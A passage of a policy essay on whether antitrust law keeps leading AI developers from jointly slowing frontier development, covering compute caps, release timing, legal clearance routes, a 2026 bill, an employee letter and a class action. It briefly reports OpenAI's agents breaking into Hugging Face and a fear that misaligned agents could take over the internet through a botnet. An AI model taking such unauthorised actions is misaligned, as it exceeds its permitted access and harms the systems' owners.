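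People at two leading developers have publicly favoured joint limits, but no agreement is publicly known. Meanwhile, much of the private investment in American AI is being spent to expand computing capacity, on chips and data centres that investors expect companies to use.

### Why a cap is legally risky

A cap on computing power restricts an input, but courts could still treat it as an output restriction because developers need that input to make new models. Defenders of the reallocation plan can reply that it would give customers more computing power, so existing models might become cheaper and faster, and output in the ordinary sense would rise.

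Two cases about cars suggest that a compute cap might violate antitrust law even if it doesn't limit sales. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The alleged harm in both cases was that the companies had held back improvements, though none had agreed to sell fewer cars. A compute cap is also meant to hold back improvements.

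Unlike the carmakers, who were accused of holding back a safety improvement, AI developers would be holding back something dangerous. A prosecutor might have some sympathy for them for that reason, but *Professional Engineers* largely prevents a court from considering it.

### What a shared release schedule would require

A release schedule sets when competitors may launch new models. To agree on one, developers would have to tell each other when they expected to finish training and report any delays. They would also have to disclose how capable their models would be, since the schedule would presumably cover only the most capable ones. Companies guard this information closely because a rival that knows a launch date can cut prices or rush out its own model first.

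The schedule would also keep finished products off the market, which is why Felstead treats a joint delay in releasing models as a likely output restriction. The 1969 complaint against the carmakers is again a close parallel, because it also alleged that they had agreed to install a pollution device only on a common date.

Suppose one company has a model ready on 1 March and its rival has one ready on 1 May, but they agree to launch both on 1 June. If the first company would have earned an extra $200 million a month, it loses $600 million and its two-month head start. The second company loses only a month of sales and no longer has to catch up. A common date favours the slower company, and the faster one has little commercial reason to accept it. The companies could take turns launching instead, but then they would be dividing the market by time, much as bidders do when they take turns winning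 contracts.

A fixed waiting period would be easier to accept. If every developer waited 30 days after giving a model to outside testers, a company two months ahead of a competitor would still launch two months earlier, and neither would need to know the other's plans. An agreement to wait would still delay products, so it would carry substantial antitrust risk. But the commercial cost would be moderate if the agreement covered the main competitors, and outsiders could easily tell whether a company had launched early if testers recorded when they received each model. Antitrust law explains the absence of a waiting period better than it explains the absence of any other joint limit on development or release. Companies may also have worried about developers outside the agreement, or seen no need to wait.

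### Launches on the same day

Developers have sometimes launched or announced products on the same day:

| Date | Announcements |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude |
| 15 February 2024 | Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's video model, Sora |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex |

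A handful of same-day announcements in three years is weak evidence of a race, though people often take them as signs of one. If three developers each made 12 notable announcements a year, on randomly chosen days out of 250 working days, chance alone would produce about 1.7 same-day pairs a year on average. Vipra and Korinek did warn in 2023 that competition to dominate the market could lead companies to release unsafe models quickly, and a company that learns of a rival's launch has an obvious reason to try to share the attention.

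Matching release dates are weak evidence of a secret schedule, even though an agreed launch date would produce them. Each company has its own reasons not to let a rival get all the attention that day, so a plaintiff would need more evidence than the dates.

### Clauses about competitors

Some developers have stated in their safety frameworks what they may do if a rival releases a dangerous model first. In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

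Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, and its 2026 policy makes several promises conditional on what competitors do.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that once a rival's dangerous model is available, withholding a similar one prevents little harm. This makes sense if anyone can download the rival's model. It is less convincing if the rival could still withdraw it, or if a second supplier would make misuse easier. The clauses could also lower standards gradually. If each company needs only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, they could all end up almost as careless without breaking their own policies.

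Antitrust risk is low because each company sets its own policy and decides for itself when to change it. The clauses save money by letting a company drop safeguards that annoy customers or delay a launch. Like Anthropic's change of policy, they suggest that developers do not want to bear the cost of caution alone.

### Claude Mythos Preview and other restraint by one company

Anthropic did bear some of that cost in April 2026, when it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model was much better than earlier ones at hacking into computer systems. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had similarly held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model for about nine months in 2019.

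Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". In a more measured outside review in June, Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The company had therefore given up general sales of its most capable kind of model for about two months. That was a real cost, but a company several months ahead can wait two months without being overtaken, and a restricted launch also advertises the product.

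The Trump administration then objected to Fable over a reported jailbreak. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026), officials had heard about it from Amazon and called Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. The supposed jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix some code, and Fable found weaknesses that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also easily identify. *AI #173* describes the episode as the White House pausing AI deployment. If a company holds back a model because the government demands it, the company has not made an agreement with a rival.

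Anthropic went further on its own in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No safety incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, the systems that detect misuse. It quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

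Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint Anthropic would like to see than it will accept alone. Antitrust law could explain why several developers have not agreed on 90 days, but not why Anthropic chose only 14 for itself, since Anthropic could lawfully have chosen 90 on its own.

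Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news may have moved the price.

### OpenAI's charter promise

OpenAI pledged in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. No other developer has promised so drastic a restraint. OpenAI would agree on the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

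Felstead points out that the charter does not define a safety-conscious project or specify how close one must come. OpenAI can therefore always deny that the condition has been met. By June 2026, Amodei was writing that another year or two of current trends would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If OpenAI shared that view and considered Anthropic safety-conscious, the condition would arguably be met. There is no public sign that OpenAI has invoked it.

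OpenAI has given up nothing for the promise so far. Keeping it would mean losing most of its business, and such an agreement would also carry antitrust risk.

### Legal exposure and commercial cost

| Arrangement | Legal exposure | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cap on single training runs | High | Medium to high, depending on the limit |
| Joint cap on total capacity | High | High, because it also limits sales |
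| Joint cap on growth | High | Low at first, then rising |
| Joint cap on the share used for capabilities | High | Medium to high: it frees chips for customers but slows new models |
| Publishing compute figures without a cap | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Shared release dates | High | High for the leader, lower for others |
| Joint waiting period before release | Medium to high | Medium |
| A company's own clause about competitors | Low | Negative |
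| Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview | Low | Medium |
| OpenAI's charter promise, if carried out | Medium to high | High |

The only evidence that developers have no joint compute caps or release schedules is that none have been reported, and this evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. Outsiders cannot see how a developer divides its computing power between research and customers, so several companies could keep to a secret cap for months without anyone noticing, even if their data centres were growing. A secret schedule would be harder to hide completely because launch dates are public, but the dates alone would not show why a company chose them. The lack of any reported joint waiting period is the hardest to interpret, because nobody is known to have offered developers one as a private agreement, and so no developer is known to have refused.

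## What the companies did to remove the legal obstacle

A company that wants to cooperate with its rivals but doubts that the law allows it can ask the Justice Department about a specific plan, register a joint research venture, press the antitrust agencies for general guidance, or ask Congress to change the law. If legal doubt is the main thing holding frontier developers back, we would expect them to have tried some of these. They have asked for guidance and legislation, but it is unclear whether any of them has submitted a plan or registered a venture.

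### Asking the Justice Department about a plan

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The companies describe in writing what they plan to do and supply the documents the department asks for. The department may say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it might, or decline to answer. It publishes its reply along with the request, though it can keep sensitive business information confidential. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

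A favourable letter doesn't change the law, and the department can change its mind. But the department says in its rules that it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure, which should reassure executives who fear prosecution. Customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

The department has cleared cooperation much like what AI developers already do. In 2000 it approved a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, to exchange information about cyber threats. ICLE cites the department's 2020 letter to Avanci, which licenses many companies' wireless patents as a package. The department found Avanci's 5G platform "unlikely to harm competition", partly because the patent owners could still license separately. The Frontier Model Forum could probably have made a good case for sharing warnings about distillation,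 and OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have made one for testing each other's unreleased models under strict limits on who saw the results.

A joint pause is a much worse candidate, because the department would have to apply the law as it stands. Under *Professional Engineers*, an argument that less competition makes the public safer is unlikely to succeed.

Felstead suggested in March 2026 that developers request business reviews and that the department encourage them to. Experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still recommending business reviews in November. Neither publication mentions a request from a developer, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has made one, because the department normally publishes a request only when it answers. Developers had some encouragement to apply in September, when a top American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible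 AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360.

### Registering a joint research venture

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to a qualifying research venture whether or not the companies register it. Registration limits what they would have to pay if they lost an antitrust suit. To register, they tell the Justice Department and the FTC who is taking part and what the venture is for within 90 days of signing an agreement. They don't need approval, and a notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

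If a court later finds that the registered conduct broke federal or state antitrust law, plaintiffs recover only their actual loss instead of three times as much. A company can also recover its lawyers' fees if the suit against it was frivolous.

Registration is an inexpensive way to reduce the risk of private lawsuits, and joint work on safety tests could probably qualify. It is unclear whether the Forum or any frontier developer has registered. Registration would not protect a joint pause, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The restrictions would have to be triggered by a specific safety problem, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The amendment could cover a pause on models that can design pathogens,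 but probably not a general slowdown.

### The agencies' guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, the two agencies had guidelines that explained how they judged collaborations between competitors. Under the guidelines' safety zone, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market, unless the agreement was of a kind that courts condemn per se.

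The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, at the end of the Biden administration. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) quotes their explanation that the guidelines "no longer provide reliable guidance to the public". The agencies also objected that safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. They offered no replacement and, according to the American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), advised companies to consult the statutes and case law. Two Republican FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

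On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. They asked, among other things, which legal, economic and technological developments any new version should account for. The Justice Department said the comments would help enforcers consider reintroducing guidance built on the old version. It limited comments to 18 pages and later extended the deadline from 24 April to 21 May (*DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

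Several of the comments discussed AI:

- The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for explicit safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.
- The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, submitted a comment by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC. He wanted more certainty about coordination on standards and safety testing, and about joint construction of data centres.
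- Andreessen Horowitz's *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) proposed thresholds based on market share and concentration. The venture capital firm, which invests in start-ups, noted that start-ups would fall well below them.
- ICLE wanted the 20 percent safety zone back and argued that the harm from legal uncertainty is hard to see, because it consists of collaborations that companies narrow, delay or never begin.

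Before the inquiry, Anthropic had urged regulators to issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are lawful. Felstead and ICLE both quote its statement that clarity "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". But neither Anthropic nor the Forum appears to have publicised a comment to the inquiry, though the agencies' files may contain one. If neither submitted a comment, they missed an easy opportunity. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, did ask a congressional subcommittee for clearer antitrust guidance that June.

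Restoring the old guidelines would not have helped the leading developers much. If three of them held 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market, their combined 60 percent would be far above both the old 20 percent limit and the 25 percent limit that ICLE recommends for research. They would benefit only from a safe harbour that covered safety work regardless of market share, and even that would probably not cover a joint pause. Withdrawing the guidelines in 2024 may have discouraged smaller forms of cooperation, but it does little to explain why there has been no pause, since the guidelines had never protected one.

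### The Banks and Schiff bill

A U.S. Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would go much further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), sponsored by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, contains two antitrust exemptions. One covers companies that exchange information or assistance about AI security risks. The other covers agreements to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI.

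The second exemption would cover pacing agreements. Its wording is broad enough to include a pause, a compute cap, a waiting period before release, or a restriction of new models to trusted customers. The risks that could justify a pacing agreement include weapons development, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft or distillation by countries such as China. Self-improving AI also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the other dangers.

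Suppose three developers fear that their models will soon be able to design their own successors, and agree to halve their training for six months. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for a reply.

A customer could still sue, and to use the exemption as a defence, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill's definition of that phrase allows other purposes only an "insubstantial part". An email in which one developer's finance chief welcomed the chance to save $500 million on computing power could become the main evidence at trial.

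The government could also still try to stop a slowdown. Even if the developers proved their good faith, the attorney general could seek an injunction by showing that their agreement was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. An administration that thinks a slowdown helps China would have an obvious argument for this, but it would have to persuade a judge.

The notice would stay secret, and the Justice Department could use it only to seek an injunction. Secrecy would protect the developers' trade secrets, but their customers and smaller rivals might not know that a joint slowdown was under way.

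The sponsors have said little about slowing down. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) opens with distillation and cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. An endorsement published by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) says the bill "does not excuse anticompetitive conduct". Just Security argues more openly for pacing. It says that pressure to release models leaves companies less time to build safeguards, and that a firm legal basis for collaboration would help with this problem as well as with distillation.

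Google's endorsement of the bill is therefore hard to interpret. Google might want the freedom to join a slowdown, but it would benefit from the provisions on distillation even if it had no interest in slowing down.

Bob Latta, a Republican, introduced the House version on 23 July, the same day as the Senate version. He had earlier offered a similar provision, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, that protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay. The July bill also explicitly protects an agreement to delay. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors in the House. The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. Gold reported in September that senators had also at one point secured a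 narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill.

### Requests for an exemption

In September 2026, as Amodei called for an antitrust waiver, OpenAI approached members of Congress to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could violate antitrust law, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026). Members of Congress can change the law, but their opinion of what it currently allows would not protect OpenAI in court.

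By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption broad enough to permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360.

These requests are some evidence for the antitrust explanation, because the companies sought the kind of legal change that a joint pause would need. But asking doesn't commit a company to anything, so one that expected Congress to refuse could ask for permission to slow down, gain a reputation for caution and carry on as before. A company might also want a broad exemption so that it could make other, more profitable agreements.

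### How officials responded

In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said at a Semafor conference that his staff discussed collaboration in AI every day. Without promising anything, he said he was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division could still crack down on unlawful collaboration.

Assefi's views soon mattered less, because a more senior official, Stanley Woodward, took over direct oversight of the division. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* dates the change to late June. Assefi had replaced Gail Slater, who left after less than a year. A company that began discussions in the spring could not have known who would decide on its request by the autumn.

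The political reception had worsened by then. The Trump administration dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", and Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity. Ferguson had wanted to keep the old guidelines, so his scepticism about an exemption does not mean he opposes guidance.

### What antitrust experts recommended

The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI development needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters. Another thought a letter would suit the issue well but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. The Chamber published a selection of anonymous answers, so they are better evidence of the range of arguments than of the profession's overall view.

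The experts had several reasons to oppose an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. A third wanted the government to regulate the developers directly, arguing that they had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep their models safe. At least one respondent would have accepted an exemption, and thought explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance to prevent a "slippery slope".

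Guidance can remove uncertainty, but it can't make an unlawful agreement lawful. It would help developers that hesitate to test each other's unreleased models, because such testing is probably already legal. It would do much less for a joint pause. One expert warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Experts who recommend guidance alone would therefore leave a broad joint slowdown open to antitrust challenge.

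| Route | Protection from private lawsuits | Would it cover a joint pause? | Known use by frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | None | Only if the department found it lawful, which is unlikely | Unclear |
| Registering a research venture | Limits damages to the actual loss | No | Unclear |
| New agency guidelines | None | Probably not | Anthropic and the Forum's director asked for clearer guidance |
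| Banks and Schiff bill | A defence, if the companies prove their purpose | Yes, after written notice | Google endorsed it |
| Broader exemption | Depends on the text | Yes, if Congress wrote it for that purpose | OpenAI approached Congress; Amodei asked for a waiver |

### Why a developer might not apply

Felstead argues that uncertainty deters even lawful cooperation, and the agencies once acknowledged this danger in their guidelines. He suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. That is plausible, but neither company has given that reason, and both had trade secrets to protect.

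If Felstead is right, companies should be eager to reduce the uncertainty. If they did not apply for clearance, that would count against his argument, unless they had good reasons not to.

*Delay* is one such reason. A review can take months, and a new model may be out of date by the time the agencies answer. This matters for a pause that responds to a sudden danger, but much less for a standing arrangement such as the Forum's information-sharing agreement, which took about a year to negotiate anyway. The government can also move quickly when it wants to. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about Covid-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

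*Disclosure* is a more serious concern for AI developers. Companies that ask the department to clear joint tests of unreleased models might have to describe what the models can do and when they expect to finish them. The department can keep some of this from the public, but its officials would still read it, and a company that has clashed with the administration may not want to share its plans with them.

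*The continuing risk of private lawsuits* makes a letter from the Justice Department less valuable. The subscribers who sued four developers in September could have done so even if the department had approved everything the companies did. But registering a research venture limits the damages, so the risk of lawsuits is a weak excuse for not registering one that qualifies.

*Fear of a negative answer* depends on what a company would do without a letter. Suppose a joint project is worth $50 million to a developer. Applying for a letter costs $2 million and has an even chance of success. A favourable letter reduces the expected legal cost to $10 million, and if the department objects, the developer abandons the project.

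| Expected legal cost without a letter | Result if it doesn't apply | Expected result if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | It goes ahead and gains $20 million | 0.5 × ($50 million − $10 million) − $2 million = $18 million |
| $60 million | It stays out and gains nothing | $18 million |

The developer that expects a legal cost of $30 million does slightly better by going ahead without asking. The one that expects $60 million should apply, because it won't go ahead without a favourable answer. Fear of refusal is therefore a better reason not to ask about cooperation that is already under way than about cooperation that antitrust law has prevented. But a developer might still not ask about prevented cooperation, such as joint countermeasures against distillation, if a refusal could cast doubt on its other arrangements, such as the warnings it already shares.

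For a joint pause, the chance of success is probably far below one half. If it were 4 percent, the same application would have an expected value of minus $0.4 million, so even a developer that sincerely wanted a pause might not apply. It would do better to ask Congress, as OpenAI did. Failing to request a letter would therefore be weak evidence about whether developers want a pause. It would be stronger evidence about whether they want joint safety testing, because they could expect a favourable answer on that.

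Developers may also have lacked a specific proposal to submit. The department reviews specific proposals, so it would ask who was taking part, what would trigger a pause and when the pause would end. Working out those terms with rivals is itself legally risky. But a single developer or an outside body such as METR could draft a proposal for the department to consider before any competitors agreed to it.

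## The 2026 call to slow down together and the lawsuit that followed

Employees of the leading developers publicly asked for a way to slow down together in July 2026, and several chief executives backed the idea in September. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, accusing them of having already illegally agreed to slow down.

### The employees' letter

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures in an early count (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later passed 1,290 (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). Most signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

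The signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz attributes much of the letter's success to this, because people could sign it without agreeing on how bad the danger was or when to act.

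Support varied widely between companies. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter on the first day, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI was fairly noncommittal about timing, saying it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

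The letter attributes the lack of a slowdown to "intense competitive pressure" and missing tools, and does not mention antitrust law. One OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, did write in his own statement that coordinating a slowdown "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues". The letter's omission is only slight evidence against the antitrust explanation, because a text that more than a thousand people have to accept leaves out a great deal, and because the antitrust problem would mostly disappear if governments imposed the slowdown.

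Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more bluntly in a comment quoted by The Next Web: "It is their company. They could just stop." This does not answer most of the signatories who explained themselves, because they thought stopping alone would not help.

### Amodei's September essay

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei went further and wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

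He had not supported the pause proposed in 2023, because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should keep training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had.

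His plan had three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

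Anthropic adopted the first step immediately and alone. Antitrust law matters mainly for the second step. Amodei wrote that some of the forms of coordination that would help most with pacing were "legally challenging" and would require government support, and he asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, governments would only have to permit the companies' discussions, not take part in them.

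The waiver's scope is less clear. In that account, it would let competitors hold safety conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, says it is meant to let companies coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. A waiver for conversations alone would be much less useful, because companies can already discuss safety lawfully if they are careful. The serious legal risk comes from agreeing to hold back products, which such a waiver would not cover.

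An American waiver would not protect the companies from EU competition law either. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability standards.

### The other companies' replies

Altman replied the same day, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk posted only "Dario is right." Hassabis does not appear to have replied in public, though in July he had proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown.

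Two days later, on Monday 14 September, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI could start on the work without first getting "an anti-trust exemption or legislation". Constantin reports that he also said OpenAI was already writing a safety case, a structured argument that a step is acceptably safe, before any training run that it expected to increase capability significantly. Earlier safety policies had concentrated on the release of finished models.

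On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three to coordinate on safety, and cited the airline industry as a precedent. That precedent supports sharing safety information, but it gives less support to a slowdown, because airlines that agreed to fly less would clearly face antitrust trouble.

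### Standards and pace

In these statements, Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly talking about different things rather than disagreeing about whether the law required them to get permission. A company can write safety cases without making an agreement with anyone, and working out common standards carries low to medium legal risk, so neither needs a waiver. A joint limit on the rate of progress probably does, and Altman did not claim otherwise in his post, nor did Lehane in his remarks. OpenAI itself asked members of Congress that month whether a coordinated slowdown could violate antitrust law.

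The publicly known details of the talks also concern standards. The talks contributed to the planned standards body, whose reported functions do not include a slowdown. But the companies may not have limited their discussions to standards. By October, Altman was describing to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. Companies can discuss a proposal without agreeing to it, but a court would want to know who discussed these and in how much detail.

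### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

Stan quotes the plaintiffs as saying that the companies' alleged agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their theory, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' responses were the acceptance, and Lehane's disclosure was the confirmation. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the companies' decision to proceed without one as proof of intent.

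The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because *Professional Engineers* largely rules out safety as a justification.

The plaintiffs allege that subscribers are paying for products that will improve more slowly. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) summarises this harm as a reduction in the value of subscriptions. If a subscription costs $20 a month and a slowdown makes it worth 5 percent less, each subscriber loses $1 a month. For 50 million subscribers over three months, that comes to $150 million, or $450 million after trebling. Under federal antitrust law, each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, and one that pays cannot make the others contribute. SpaceXAI could therefore in principle owe the full amount based on three words from Musk and any other evidence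 the plaintiffs find.

### How the companies could defend themselves

The companies will probably argue first that they never agreed to anything. When Altman wrote "I agree", he was sharing an opinion. His actual promise was to give evaluators more access, which restricts nobody's output. No executive publicly said how much the companies would slow down, when they would start or how long it would last. Under *Twombly*, similar behaviour alone would not be enough to support the claim, and there was hardly any here. The case against Google looks weakest on the public record because it rests largely on Lehane's account of the talks.

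The order of events is also awkward for the plaintiffs, because the talks that Lehane disclosed began before Amodei published his essay and so cannot have been a response to an offer in it. The plaintiffs could argue that the companies made the real agreement during the weeks of talks before the essay, and that the essay only announced it. They would need evidence, and the best place to look would be the companies' own records, which they can demand only if the case survives a motion to dismiss. *Interstate Circuit*, the case about the cinema operator's letter, gives them some hope.

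The right to lobby is a limited defence here, because the lawsuit targets what the companies allegedly agreed to do without regulation. *Noerr* protects companies that jointly ask for a law, and it plainly covers Amodei's request for a waiver. But according to Fortune, the plaintiffs say they have no objection to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

Proving harm may be the plaintiffs' hardest task. When they sued, six days after the essay, no company was known to have delayed a product because of it. An agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out, but a private plaintiff who wants damages still has to show a loss. The claim for an injunction is stronger because it requires only a threatened loss. But while a court could forbid the companies to coordinate, it would be very unlikely to order any of them to train faster. Companies whose subscription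 terms require arbitration might also try to keep subscribers out of court.

By early December, news outlets had reported no ruling and no motion to dismiss. This probably means little, because courts often give defendants in large class actions months to respond.

### The November essay and its speed limits

Amodei returned to the subject in November, after the administration had rejected both the slowdown and the exemption. He now proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" and control the pace of frontier development in general. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

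Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research, which could serve as a speed limit on self-improvement. If AI eventually becomes able to design and train its successor in a week, a company with no limit could go through 52 generations in a year. Waiting 90 days before using each new model to help build the next would reduce that to fewer than four, and the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself would reduce it to about 17. The wait hardly affects a company whose models take six months to develop, but it would tightly constrain the rapid self-improvement that worries Amodei most.

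The speed limit would compel companies to slow down together, whereas the waiver requested in September would only permit them to. If antitrust law were the only thing stopping developers, permission would be enough. By asking for a mandate, Amodei implied that it would not be, presumably because some competitors would carry on. That is evidence for the cost explanation, or at least for the view that removing legal risk would not produce a slowdown by itself. It is not strong evidence, because a mandate also protects companies from antitrust suits more securely than a waiver does and lets an elected legislature set the terms.

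A company can also propose detailed terms to Congress without antitrust risk. The September essay gives no figure for how much progress should slow. Antitrust might explain that vagueness if the proposal is addressed to rivals, since a public proposal of that kind can look like an invitation to collude, but it cannot explain vagueness in a proposal for legislation.

OpenAI's position moved in a similar direction. In September, Lehane said the company favoured Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's framework for federal AI governance and was open to a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks, according to Claims Journal. In November, Pachocki called for industry-wide limits on models, based partly on perplexity.

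### What changed in training and releases

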